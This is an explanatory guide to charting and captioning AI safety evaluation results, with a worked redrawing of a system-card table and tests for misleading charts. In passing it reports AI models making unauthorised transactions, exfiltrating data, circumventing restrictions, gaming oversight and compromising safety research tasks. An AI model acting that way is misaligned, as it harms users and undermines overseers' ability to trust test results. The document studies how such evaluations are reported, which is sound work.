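> The chart shows the share of attempts that produced each failure; lower is better. Lines show 95% intervals for the average rate. There were 400 attempts for harmful instructions, 120 for false reports, 200 for privacy leaks, 50 for purchases and 30 for file deletions. Failure types follow the test plan's order, not severity. An AI model judged every attempt, and nobody checked its labels. External filters were off. The tests differ in difficulty, so the chart does not show which failure the assistant is most prone to. It also does not show which failure does the most harm.

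This caption is long for a slide. It can drop the list of attempts and the direction if the designer prints the count beside each dot, such as "6 of 50" for purchases, and writes "lower is better" on the axis. If it has to be shorter still, the last sentence should stay, because it rules out the two conclusions readers are most likely to draw.

### How titles steer readers

Several experiments suggest that the title deserves the most care. In *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018) showed 104 people in the United States two charts, each of which could support either side of a political dispute. One showed that the country had accepted many Syrian refugees but few relative to its population. Each person saw a title that truthfully described only one of these facts. The other chart, about the defence budget, worked the same way.

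The researchers later asked participants for each chart's main message. About half of the answers were neutral. Of the 101 that took a side, 77 favored the same side as the title. Yet at least 80% of participants rated the information as neutral, often saying it was only statistics. One participant repeated the title's message as the chart's main point, then said the title was not important enough to remember.

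In a follow-up study, *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*, Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019) showed 200 people charts with titles that did not match them. Half of the participants saw a chart that highlighted data not mentioned in the title, and the other half saw a chart that left out the data the title described. About half of the messages they recalled named only the topic, a third matched the title and a sixth matched the chart. Even when the chart did not contain the title's data, participants called the title appropriate in 60% of responses.

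These studies compared slanted titles only with each other, so they do not show how much a title changes readers' conclusions compared with having no title. The 2018 study also found that the title's slant had no significant effect on people's opinions. Still, it is good evidence that a true title can determine which fact people remember. If a chart shows that Assistant A refuses more harmful requests and more harmless requests than Assistant B, a fair title has to mention both.

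A title should still state a message, because a vague one leaves readers to find their own. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work by Borkin and colleagues, who found that people recalled a chart's message more accurately when the title stated it. For the four assistants with different failure rates, the tests support the title "Assistant D failed most often on requests from this pool", but not "Assistant D is the least safe".

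Someone other than the developer's staff should check such titles. When Kong and colleagues asked people to write neutral titles, some wrote ones slanted toward their own views.

A chart's title and its shape can both affect the pattern readers see. In *Quick-View Takeaways* (2026), a study of line charts, readers agreed more often with the intended pattern when the title was longer or more emotional. The related paper *How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?* (2026) suggests that a conspicuous shape can guide readers when the title tells them little. Readers may therefore still see a ranking in bars arranged from tallest to shortest, even if the title is careful not to imply one.

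### Small print or a different drawing

Following all this advice could produce eight lines of small print that nobody reads. *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation* (2022) gives some support to this worry. Among people who had missed errors in news-style data stories, the most common reason they gave, at 45%, was that their attention had been elsewhere. One person had compared the heights of the bars without looking at the values printed on them.

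Even a warning that people read may not be enough. When Yang and colleagues explained cut-off axes right before participants judged the charts, the exaggeration shrank but did not disappear. A footnote will usually get far less attention than that explanation.

In *Why More Text is (Often) Better*, Stokes and Hearst (2022) report that people choosing between charts with little text and charts with many annotations tended to prefer more text. They commented most often on context, and wanted to be informed even if that made the chart less simple. So notes need not put readers off, but a preference for charts with notes doesn't show that readers notice a caveat and apply it.

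*Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, by Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues, compares correcting a chart with text to redrawing it. In the study, 441 people in the United States saw bar charts with cut-off axes and rated the difference between two bars from 0 to 100. Each participant then saw one of four corrections: an accurately redrawn chart, a visual cue, a text on how to read the chart, or a warning about possible deception. Corrections lowered the ratings by 12 points on average. The redrawn chart worked significantly better than the other three, which did not differ significantly from each other.

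A week later, participants rated the original misleading charts 6 points lower than at first, and the kind of correction no longer made a significant difference. Every participant had received a correction, so some of that drop may come from seeing the charts twice. They also rated differences in accurate charts lower after the corrections. Warnings can evidently make people discount real differences too, which would be harmful if one system is much less safe.

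None of these experiments tested a caveat such as "these tests differ in difficulty". But they suggest that if a chart would mislead readers without a note, the designer should redraw it rather than rely on the note. For example, she can put failure types with incomparable tests in separate panels, each with its own heading, instead of printing "not comparable" under one sorted row of bars. Notes should give facts that are hard to draw, such as who judged the responses.

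Visual warnings are not necessarily better than written ones. Correll and colleagues tried drawing a gap in cut-off bars, which showed readers that the proportions were wrong but did not correct them. Starting the axis at zero removes the problem.

### Zeros and missing results

Missing results are a case where the drawing has to carry the limit, because an empty cell can mean several things. File deletion gives an example of each:

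| Result | Example | In a table | In a heat map | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The assistant wrongly deleted nothing in 30 attempts | "0 of 30" | Palest shade, with the count | The failure did not occur in these attempts |
| Not tested | The tester ran out of time before the file tests | "Not tested" | White with diagonal lines | Nothing about file deletion |
| Not reported | The developer published no result and may or may not have run the test | "Not reported" | White with a question mark | Nothing about file deletion, but something about disclosure |
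| Not applicable | The assistant has no access to files | "Not applicable" | White with a dash | This version cannot delete files |

The last three need a key or must be written out in words. Grey is a poor choice for them because it can look like a middling value in a black-and-white printout. None of the four results has a visible bar in a bar chart, so the designer should write the words where the bar would start.

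Someone compiling results from published cards usually cannot tell whether a developer skipped a test or kept the result private, so "not reported" is the only accurate label. "Not applicable" can become inaccurate when the assistant changes. If the next version can open files, the label for tests that require opening files should change to "not tested" until someone runs them.

If software treats an empty cell as zero, a missing test makes a system look safer. The office assistant's rates for the other four failure types are 6%, 10%, 5% and 12%, which average 8.25%. Counting the untested fifth type as zero lowers the average to 6.6%.

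A real zero also needs a denominator. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra circumvented restrictions in 0.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.2% when given instructions on when to ask for approval. OpenAI's table doesn't give the number of attempts, but a rate that rounds to 0.2% requires at least 400. If Astra also had 400 attempts and never failed, its Wilson interval would reach about 1% and include Sol's rate. The 0.0% may not be an exact zero either, because one failure in 2,500 attempts would round to it. A count such as "0 of 400" would show that the zero is exact and let readers calculate the interval.

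Even people who work on reporting standards use blanks inconsistently. *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, the EvalEval Coalition's guide to a public collection of AI test results, says that a blank means "not reported", never an estimate, and warns against treating a missing value as a low score. But *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduces the collection, compares its scheme with others in a table where a blank means "out of scope". The table's key explains this, but a reader who had just learned the other meaning could easily misread the table.

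### What reporting schemes ask for

Evaluators should already record much of the information a caption needs. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list for reports on AI evaluations. The list covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Access includes whether they tested the system with or without its safeguards. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

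The researchers scored 20 published reports on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested but only 0.35 for access. These averages assume the two steps on the scale are equal, but the low figure for access suggests that a designer will often have trouble finding out which safeguards were on. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that openly states and justifies having had no review gets full marks for that item.

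Evaluation Cards cover a test from design to publication and have been applied to about 102,000 existing results. For each result, the system flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported it and whether differences in setup prevent a comparison. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results.

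The scheme also traces each score to a specific benchmark, subset and scoring rule. This is useful for captions, since "score on privacy tests" could refer to several measurements.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 review by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It says Anthropic disclosed several ways in which safety had got worse, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". For instance, in tests by the UK's AI institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The review found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

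The main lists in Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards cover what evaluators should disclose, and Simula's published findings cover disclosure, reproducibility and framing. Neither the lists nor the findings amount to rules for charts, so an evaluator could supply every item on both lists and still sort incomparable failure types from "worst" to "best". Simula's criticism does suggest one rule: if a figure shows both gains and losses, its title should not mention only the gains.

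### Correcting a published figure

Staufer and colleagues also ask evaluators to give people a way to get errors corrected. OpenAI's Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, shows how a developer can correct a figure openly, and what the correction can leave out. Six days later, OpenAI removed a metric-comparison plot from the card's section on metagaming, "to reduce confusion". Metagaming is a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The section also covers oversight gaming, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean.

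OpenAI announced the plot's removal in the card's change log and at the start of the section, with the date. It also clarified the definitions and added examples of both behaviours. This is much better than silently deleting the plot, but OpenAI does not say what was confusing about it. One possibility is that oversight gaming is a special case of metagaming, so readers could mistake the two for separate behaviours and add their rates together. Without an explanation, anyone who had copied the plot cannot tell which conclusion to give up.

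On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests. It added a dated note at the start of the section on those tests, giving the cause as a misconfiguration in the earlier runs. The note omits the old scores, so readers cannot tell from it how much the scores changed.

A complete correction would give the date, the cause, the old and new values, and any conclusion that no longer holds. It should also include a redrawn figure where possible, since that was the most effective immediate correction in Wijnker and colleagues' experiment. A version date inside every figure would let readers check whether their copy is out of date. For the office assistant, the note could read: "Corrected on 12 May: the purchase test had 60 attempts, not 50. The failure rate is 10%, not 12%, and is no longer higher than the rate for false reports."

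## Redrawing a published table and testing the result

One table in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra raises most of the problems designers face with categorical results. It shows how often four models caused "misaligned outcomes" in simulated workplaces, where they used applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complex permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The models worked with and without a confirmation policy, which tells them when to ask for the user's approval and applies to users by default. Each cell below gives the percentage without the policy, then the percentage with it.

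| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 19.7 → 7.2 | 13.5 → 5.7 | 18.8 → 8.0 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5 → 5.3 | 24.6 → 4.6 | 38.0 → 7.4 | 6.8 → 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 15.4 → 8.5 | 9.6 → 4.6 | 14.1 → 8.8 | 4.3 → 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.4 → 0.0 | 2.4 → 0.0 | 2.9 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
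| Security weakening | 7.3 → 2.1 | 4.7 → 0.3 | 8.1 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 15.6 → 7.3 | 10.6 → 6.6 | 12.9 → 8.4 | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

### What the overall rate can mean

The rows must have different denominators, because the highest row exceeds the overall rate for all four models, with and without the policy. For example, Astra's overall rate without the policy is 3.4%, but its rate of unauthorised transactions is 6.8%. Most readers will take the overall rate for the share of runs in which anything went wrong. If OpenAI had checked every run for every outcome, that share would be at least as high as the highest row.

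The table gives a rough upper limit on the share of Sol's runs that OpenAI checked for unauthorised transactions. Suppose the overall rate, 18.8%, is the share of all Sol's runs with at least one bad outcome. Runs with unauthorised transactions then make up at most 18.8% of the total. They were 38.0% of the runs checked for them, so OpenAI can have checked at most 18.8/38.0, or just under half, of Sol's runs.

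The overall rate is also unlikely to be a weighted average of the rows, with each run testing for a single outcome. If Terra and Astra faced the same mix of tasks, their results with the policy would mean that less than 1% of the runs tested for the four rarest outcomes combined. OpenAI probably checked many runs for several outcomes, or used some other rule, but the card doesn't explain the calculation. It also gives no numbers of runs or intervals for this table, though it gives intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests.

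Other summary figures for similar tests do not help. On its page about using Astra at work, OpenAI reports that the model produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol. The overall rates in the table imply reductions of 82% without the policy and 62.5% with it, so the 89% may come from a different test. The card's appendix gives an overall rate of 0.84% for Astra in a new always-on product, using a harder selection of the workplace cases. That rate is still lower than 3.0%, probably because it includes only severe misalignment. Charting the two rates side by side would suggest an improvement that nobody measured.

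### Three tempting charts

A designer might show Astra's weaknesses with sorted bars. Without the policy, unauthorised transactions come first at 6.8% and data exfiltration second at 4.3%. With the policy, exfiltration comes first at 4.5% and transactions second at 4.3%. The order changes because transactions are clearly lower with the policy, while exfiltration is almost the same. But a reader comparing the two charts could conclude that the policy turned exfiltration into Astra's main problem. Neither chart shows a main problem, because OpenAI may have written harder tasks for one outcome than for the other.

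Stacked bars would fit all four models into one figure but mislead readers, because the seven rates have different denominators and should not be added. Without the policy, Astra's rates add up to 12.8%, almost four times its overall rate. Sol's add up to 77.2%, which looks as if three runs in four went wrong, when its overall rate is 18.8%. Sol would also look like the worst model, because Luna's rates add up to only 75.2%, even though Luna has the highest overall rate, at 19.7%. Stretching every bar to 100% would not help, because it would present transactions as 53% of Astra's failures.

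The radar chart is the worst of the three. As shown earlier, its area depends on the products of neighbouring values, and four of Astra's seven rates without the policy are 0.0%. If the designer places a zero between each pair of non-zero rates, every product is zero and the shape collapses into three spikes with no area. In the table's order, transactions and exfiltration are neighbours, so a visible sliver appears. The same seven rates can look like some misbehaviour or practically none, depending on the order of the axes.

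### The redrawing

The table supports a more modest chart, which a designer can build in seven steps:

1. Enter the 56 rates for the seven outcomes in a data file and leave out the overall rates. Record each 0.0% as a value, not as an empty cell.
2. Give each outcome its own panel, in the table's order, with clear space between panels. Print "OpenAI's order, not severity" under the title.
3. List the four models in every panel in the same order as in the table, with their names beside the rows.
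4. Mark the rate without the policy with a hollow dot and the rate with it with a filled dot. Join the two with a thin grey line.
5. Use one axis for all panels, from 0% to 40%, labelled "share of runs checked for this outcome; lower is better". Print the value beside each dot.
6. Leave out totals, averages, ranks and any colour that implies a verdict.
7. Leave out intervals, and write "number of runs not reported" in each panel heading.

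The joined dots come from a redesign discussed in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design* (Kindlmann and Scheidegger, 2014). Jonathan Schwabish redrew a New York Times chart of the shares of women and men in senior management in various countries, joining the two dots for each country with a line whose length changes with the gap. In the safety chart, the length of the line shows how much each model's rate changed with the policy.

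The common axis makes small changes hard to see. On a chart 12 cm wide, one percentage point takes up 3 mm, so Astra's change from 0.0% to 0.3% for service disruption is less than a millimetre. A common axis also makes it easy to compare outcomes across panels, which the data do not support. But separate axes would be worse, because a rate of 0.4% could then fill as much of its panel as one of 38%. Printing the values makes the small rates readable, and the gaps and headings discourage comparison across panels but don't prevent it.

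A suitable title and caption would be:

> How often four OpenAI models caused seven kinds of unwanted outcome in simulated office work
>
> OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke failures, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Hollow dots show runs without instructions on when to ask for approval. Filled dots show runs with those instructions, which users get by default. OpenAI's table omits the number of runs and the judge, so readers cannot compute intervals, test any difference or work out how many runs had several bad outcomes. The chart does not show which outcome a model is most prone to or which does the most harm. Source: GPT-6 Astra System Card, as revised on 29 September 2026.

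This version makes two patterns easier to see than the table does. First, Astra has the lowest rate in every panel without the policy, often by a wide margin, but with the policy, which most users will have, its lead over Terra nearly disappears for transactions (4.3% against 4.6%) and exfiltration (4.5% against 4.6%). The largest remaining gap is in unauthorised external communication (1.4% against 6.6%). Second, rates dropped much more with the policy for the older models than for Astra. A headline based only on Astra's fall from 3.4% to 3.0% would miss this, as well as the small rises in exfiltration and service disruption.

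### A formal basis for testing charts

Kindlmann and Scheidegger turn an idea close to Mackinlay's expressiveness criterion into something a designer can try out, by changing the data and checking whether the picture changes to match. They write this as an equation:

v(r₂(α(data))) = ω(v(r₁(data)))

Here α is a change to the data, r₁ and r₂ are two ways of storing data, v is the drawing method, and ω is a change to the picture. Changing the data and then drawing it should give the same picture as drawing the original data and then changing the picture. For example, if α raises Astra's transaction rate by two points, ω should move one dot two points to the right and change nothing else. *Algebraic Visualization Design for Pedagogy* describes this as treating a chart as a map from changes in data to changes in what people see.

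The equation leads to three principles. Under representation invariance, storing the same data differently should not alter the picture. Unambiguous data depiction requires different data to produce different pictures. Visual-data correspondence requires important changes in the data to match noticeable changes in the picture, and vice versa. Kindlmann and Scheidegger name four ways a chart can break these principles:

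| Failure | What happens | Example with OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinator | The same data give a different impression when someone stores or lists them differently | Reordering a radar chart's axes makes Astra's area appear or vanish |
| Confuser | Different data give the same picture | A rate of 4.5% from 200 runs has the same dot as one from 20,000 runs |
| Jumbler | An important change in the data becomes hard to read in the picture | In a stacked bar, a lower transaction rate shifts every segment above it |
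| Misleader | An obvious change in the picture matches a trivial change in the data | Two sorted bars trade places because of a 0.2-point difference |

When a chart implies facts the data lack, the cause can be either a hallucinator or a misleader in Kindlmann and Scheidegger's scheme, a distinction Mackinlay's criterion does not make. Their scheme is also stricter about the order of labels, which Mackinlay expected readers to ignore. They count any bar chart of unordered items as an invariance failure, because reordering the bars changes what people see. For the management data, they prefer a scatterplot with women's rates on one axis and men's on the other, because reordering the countries does not move any point.

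By that standard, the redrawing above also fails, because someone has to choose which panel comes first. A scatterplot of Astra's rates without and with the policy would pass, but it would replace the hallucinator with a confuser, because three of Astra's seven outcomes would share a single point at zero. The scatterplot would also put outcomes with different tests on the same axes, where readers are likely to compare them. For this table, panels in a stated order seem the less flawed choice.

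McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020), in *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, turned the equation into automatic tests. They define a mirage as a chart that seems at first to support a message but no longer does when someone examines the chart, data or analysis more closely. They borrowed the testing method from software engineering, where programmers often cannot know a program's correct output but do know how it should respond to a change in the input.

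Their prototype shuffles the rows of the data file, resamples the records behind each bar, cuts every category to the size of the smallest one, or reassigns values to categories at random. To check whether these tests detect weak data, they made 600 datasets, each charted as two averages. They varied the gap between the averages, the sample size, the number of outliers and the spread, and ran each test 100 times per chart. Under these tests, bar heights generally became less stable as the data became less reliable.

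That is reasonable evidence that the tests can flag a fragile difference between two bars. No readers took part, so the simulation does not show that the flagged charts misled anyone or that anyone would have noticed a warning. The researchers also did not settle how much instability should count as a failure. A failed test is a reason for a reviewer to look at the chart again, but it does not prove that the chart is faulty.

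### Running the tests

Seven tests suit categorical safety results. They extend McNutt and colleagues' method to problems that software cannot easily detect. Most of the tests need only a spreadsheet and a printer.

| Test | What the reviewer does | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Puts the categories in a random order | The apparent message changes |
| Split | Divides one category into two | An average, total or rank elsewhere in the chart changes |
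| Resample | Draws new counts at random from the recorded outcomes | The order changes in many of the new charts |
| Complement | Plots successes instead of failures | A difference that looked huge now looks tiny, or the reverse |
| Colour | Prints the chart in greyscale, then swaps the colours of two categories | Categories merge, or one looks graver than before |
| Crop | Cuts off the title, caption and notes | A new reader misjudges what the percentages measure |
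| Reader | Asks people which category is worst | They name one, although nobody applied a severity rule |

In the shuffle test, the reviewer has to move the categories on the page. McNutt and colleagues' own shuffle only reorders the rows of the data file, which is too weak here because many charting programs then sort the categories as before and produce the same picture. Shuffling the sorted bar chart of Astra's results removes the downward steps from 6.8% to zero, which shows that the impression of a ranking came largely from the order. In the redrawn chart, the panels change places but their contents stay the same.

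The reviewer can test the summaries by splitting an outcome in two, even though the table does not divide any outcome further. The plain average of Astra's seven rates without the policy is 1.8%. Splitting destructive action into "deleting files" and "overwriting files", both at zero, lowers the average to 1.6% even though the model has not changed. The redrawn chart gains a panel, and the other panels do not change.

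Splitting a category by accident can do more damage. In an example from McNutt and colleagues, many entries for category A appear as a lower-case "a". A case-sensitive filter leaves these out, so B appears to have much higher sales than A. Merging the two spellings reverses the result. A safety chart can go wrong in the same way if one judge writes "privacy leak" and another writes "Privacy leak", so the reviewer should check the list of distinct labels first.

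Resampling the results requires assuming a number of runs, because OpenAI's table has no counts. With 1,000 independent runs for each outcome, transactions would stay above exfiltration in about 99% of resamples of Astra's results without the policy, so that ranking may be sound as a description of these tasks. With the policy, exfiltration would stay above transactions in only about 57% of resamples, so that ranking is almost certainly meaningless. The two rates with the policy are 4.5% and 4.3%, and OpenAI would need roughly 80,000 runs of each type for a 95% interval on a gap that small to exclude zero.

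Resampling makes zeros look more certain than they are. If a model never failed, every resample also has no failures, so the rate stays at exactly 0%. Astra's three zeros with the policy would look equally stable whether they came from 10 runs or 10,000. The reviewer instead needs an upper bound suited to a zero count, such as the Wilson limit.

The test is easy to run when the counts are available. In the invented round with the office assistant, purchases (12%) rank above false reports (10%) in only about 63% of resamples. It also helps to cut every category to the size of the smallest sample, because the assistant had just 30 chances to delete a file wrongly. If the reviewer repeatedly picks 30 of the 400 attempts at harmful instructions at random, about 15% of those samples contain no failures, so the assistant's clean record on file deletion looks much less remarkable.

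**Complement.** Without the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant runs and Astra in 6.8%. In a bar chart, Sol's bar is 5.6 times as long as Astra's. If the bars instead show the runs without unauthorised transactions, 62.0% for Sol and 93.2% for Astra, the longer bar is only 1.5 times as long as the shorter. In a dot plot at the same scale, the dots are 31.2 points apart in both versions, and one version is the mirror image of the other. The redrawn chart passes this test as long as its title does not mention a ratio.

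**Colour.** The redrawing uses hollow and filled dots and written names, so it stays readable in greyscale. The swap is more useful for charts with many colours. Kindlmann and Scheidegger show a map of unemployment in ordered bands, each with a different hue of about the same lightness. Swapping the hues gives an equally plausible map, although swapping the bands themselves would make no sense. This mismatch is a misleader, and a grey scale from light to dark fixes it. Failure types have no order, so their colours should be interchangeable. If swapping the colours of data exfiltration and service disruption makes one of them look more alarming, the colours imply an order that the data lack.

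**Cropping** out the title and caption leaves the names of the outcomes and models, the axis label, the printed values and the warning that OpenAI did not report the number of runs. It removes the explanation of the hollow and filled dots, so the designer should label one pair directly in the first panel. It also removes the fact that OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke failures, but changing the axis label to "share of adversarial test runs checked for this outcome" would preserve that. McNutt and colleagues note that the influence of titles is hard to detect by algorithm, so this test is best run by showing the cropped image to someone who has not seen the card.

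McNutt and colleagues propose asking readers questions about charts that software has altered, but did not try it. A small version is feasible for a safety report. One group sees the outcomes in the table's order, and another sees them shuffled. Both answer "Which outcome is the most dangerous?", with "The chart does not show this" among the options. If each group tends to name whichever outcome comes first, the order is misleading people. If both groups name data exfiltration, they may be relying on their own views about harm, which a redesign cannot remove.

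The reviewer should also ask questions the chart can answer, such as which model had the lowest rate of unauthorised transactions without the policy. Otherwise an unreadable chart could pass the test because it left everyone unsure. A small group gives only weak evidence, since even if none of 20 readers names a worst outcome, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of readers who would name one extends to 16%. Nobody has run this test on the redrawn chart, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and experiments with other charts.

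Redrawing the table cannot show how many runs are behind each rate. If OpenAI had tested each outcome 100 times more often and found the same rates, every dot would be in the same place, and readers could not tell that the evidence was much stronger. Only OpenAI can fix this, by publishing the number of runs and failures behind each rate.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Check | If the answer is no |
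|---|---|
| Does the figure state what one case is, and how many attempts each goal received? | Ask for both before judging any rate |
| Does every category have a denominator limited to cases that could have produced that outcome? | Print the counts, or write that the developer did not report them |
| Did the systems face the same cases, attempts, safeguards and judging? | Separate them, and remove any ranking |
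| Does each case have exactly one label, if the chart shows parts of a whole? | Replace the pie, treemap or stacked bar with separate marks |
| Does the figure state its rule of order, and did someone choose the rule before seeing the results? | Use the test plan's order |
| Do bars start at zero, and does each length match its printed value? | Redraw from the data file |
| Does the same message survive a shuffle, a split and a switch from failures to successes? | Change the chart type or narrow the title |
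| Do intervals or tests support every difference that the title or layout emphasises? | Remove the claim, or show which items the tests could not separate |
| Can readers tell a measured zero from a missing test, and see how many attempts produced the zero? | Write "0 of 30", "not tested" or "not reported" |
| Do severity levels, weights, grades and colour boundaries follow a published rule? | Show the separate results without them |
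| Can someone with only a greyscale copy of the image explain what the percentages measure? | Move the missing facts into headings and axis labels |
| Do test readers decline to name a worst category when the data cannot identify one? | Redraw before adding another note |
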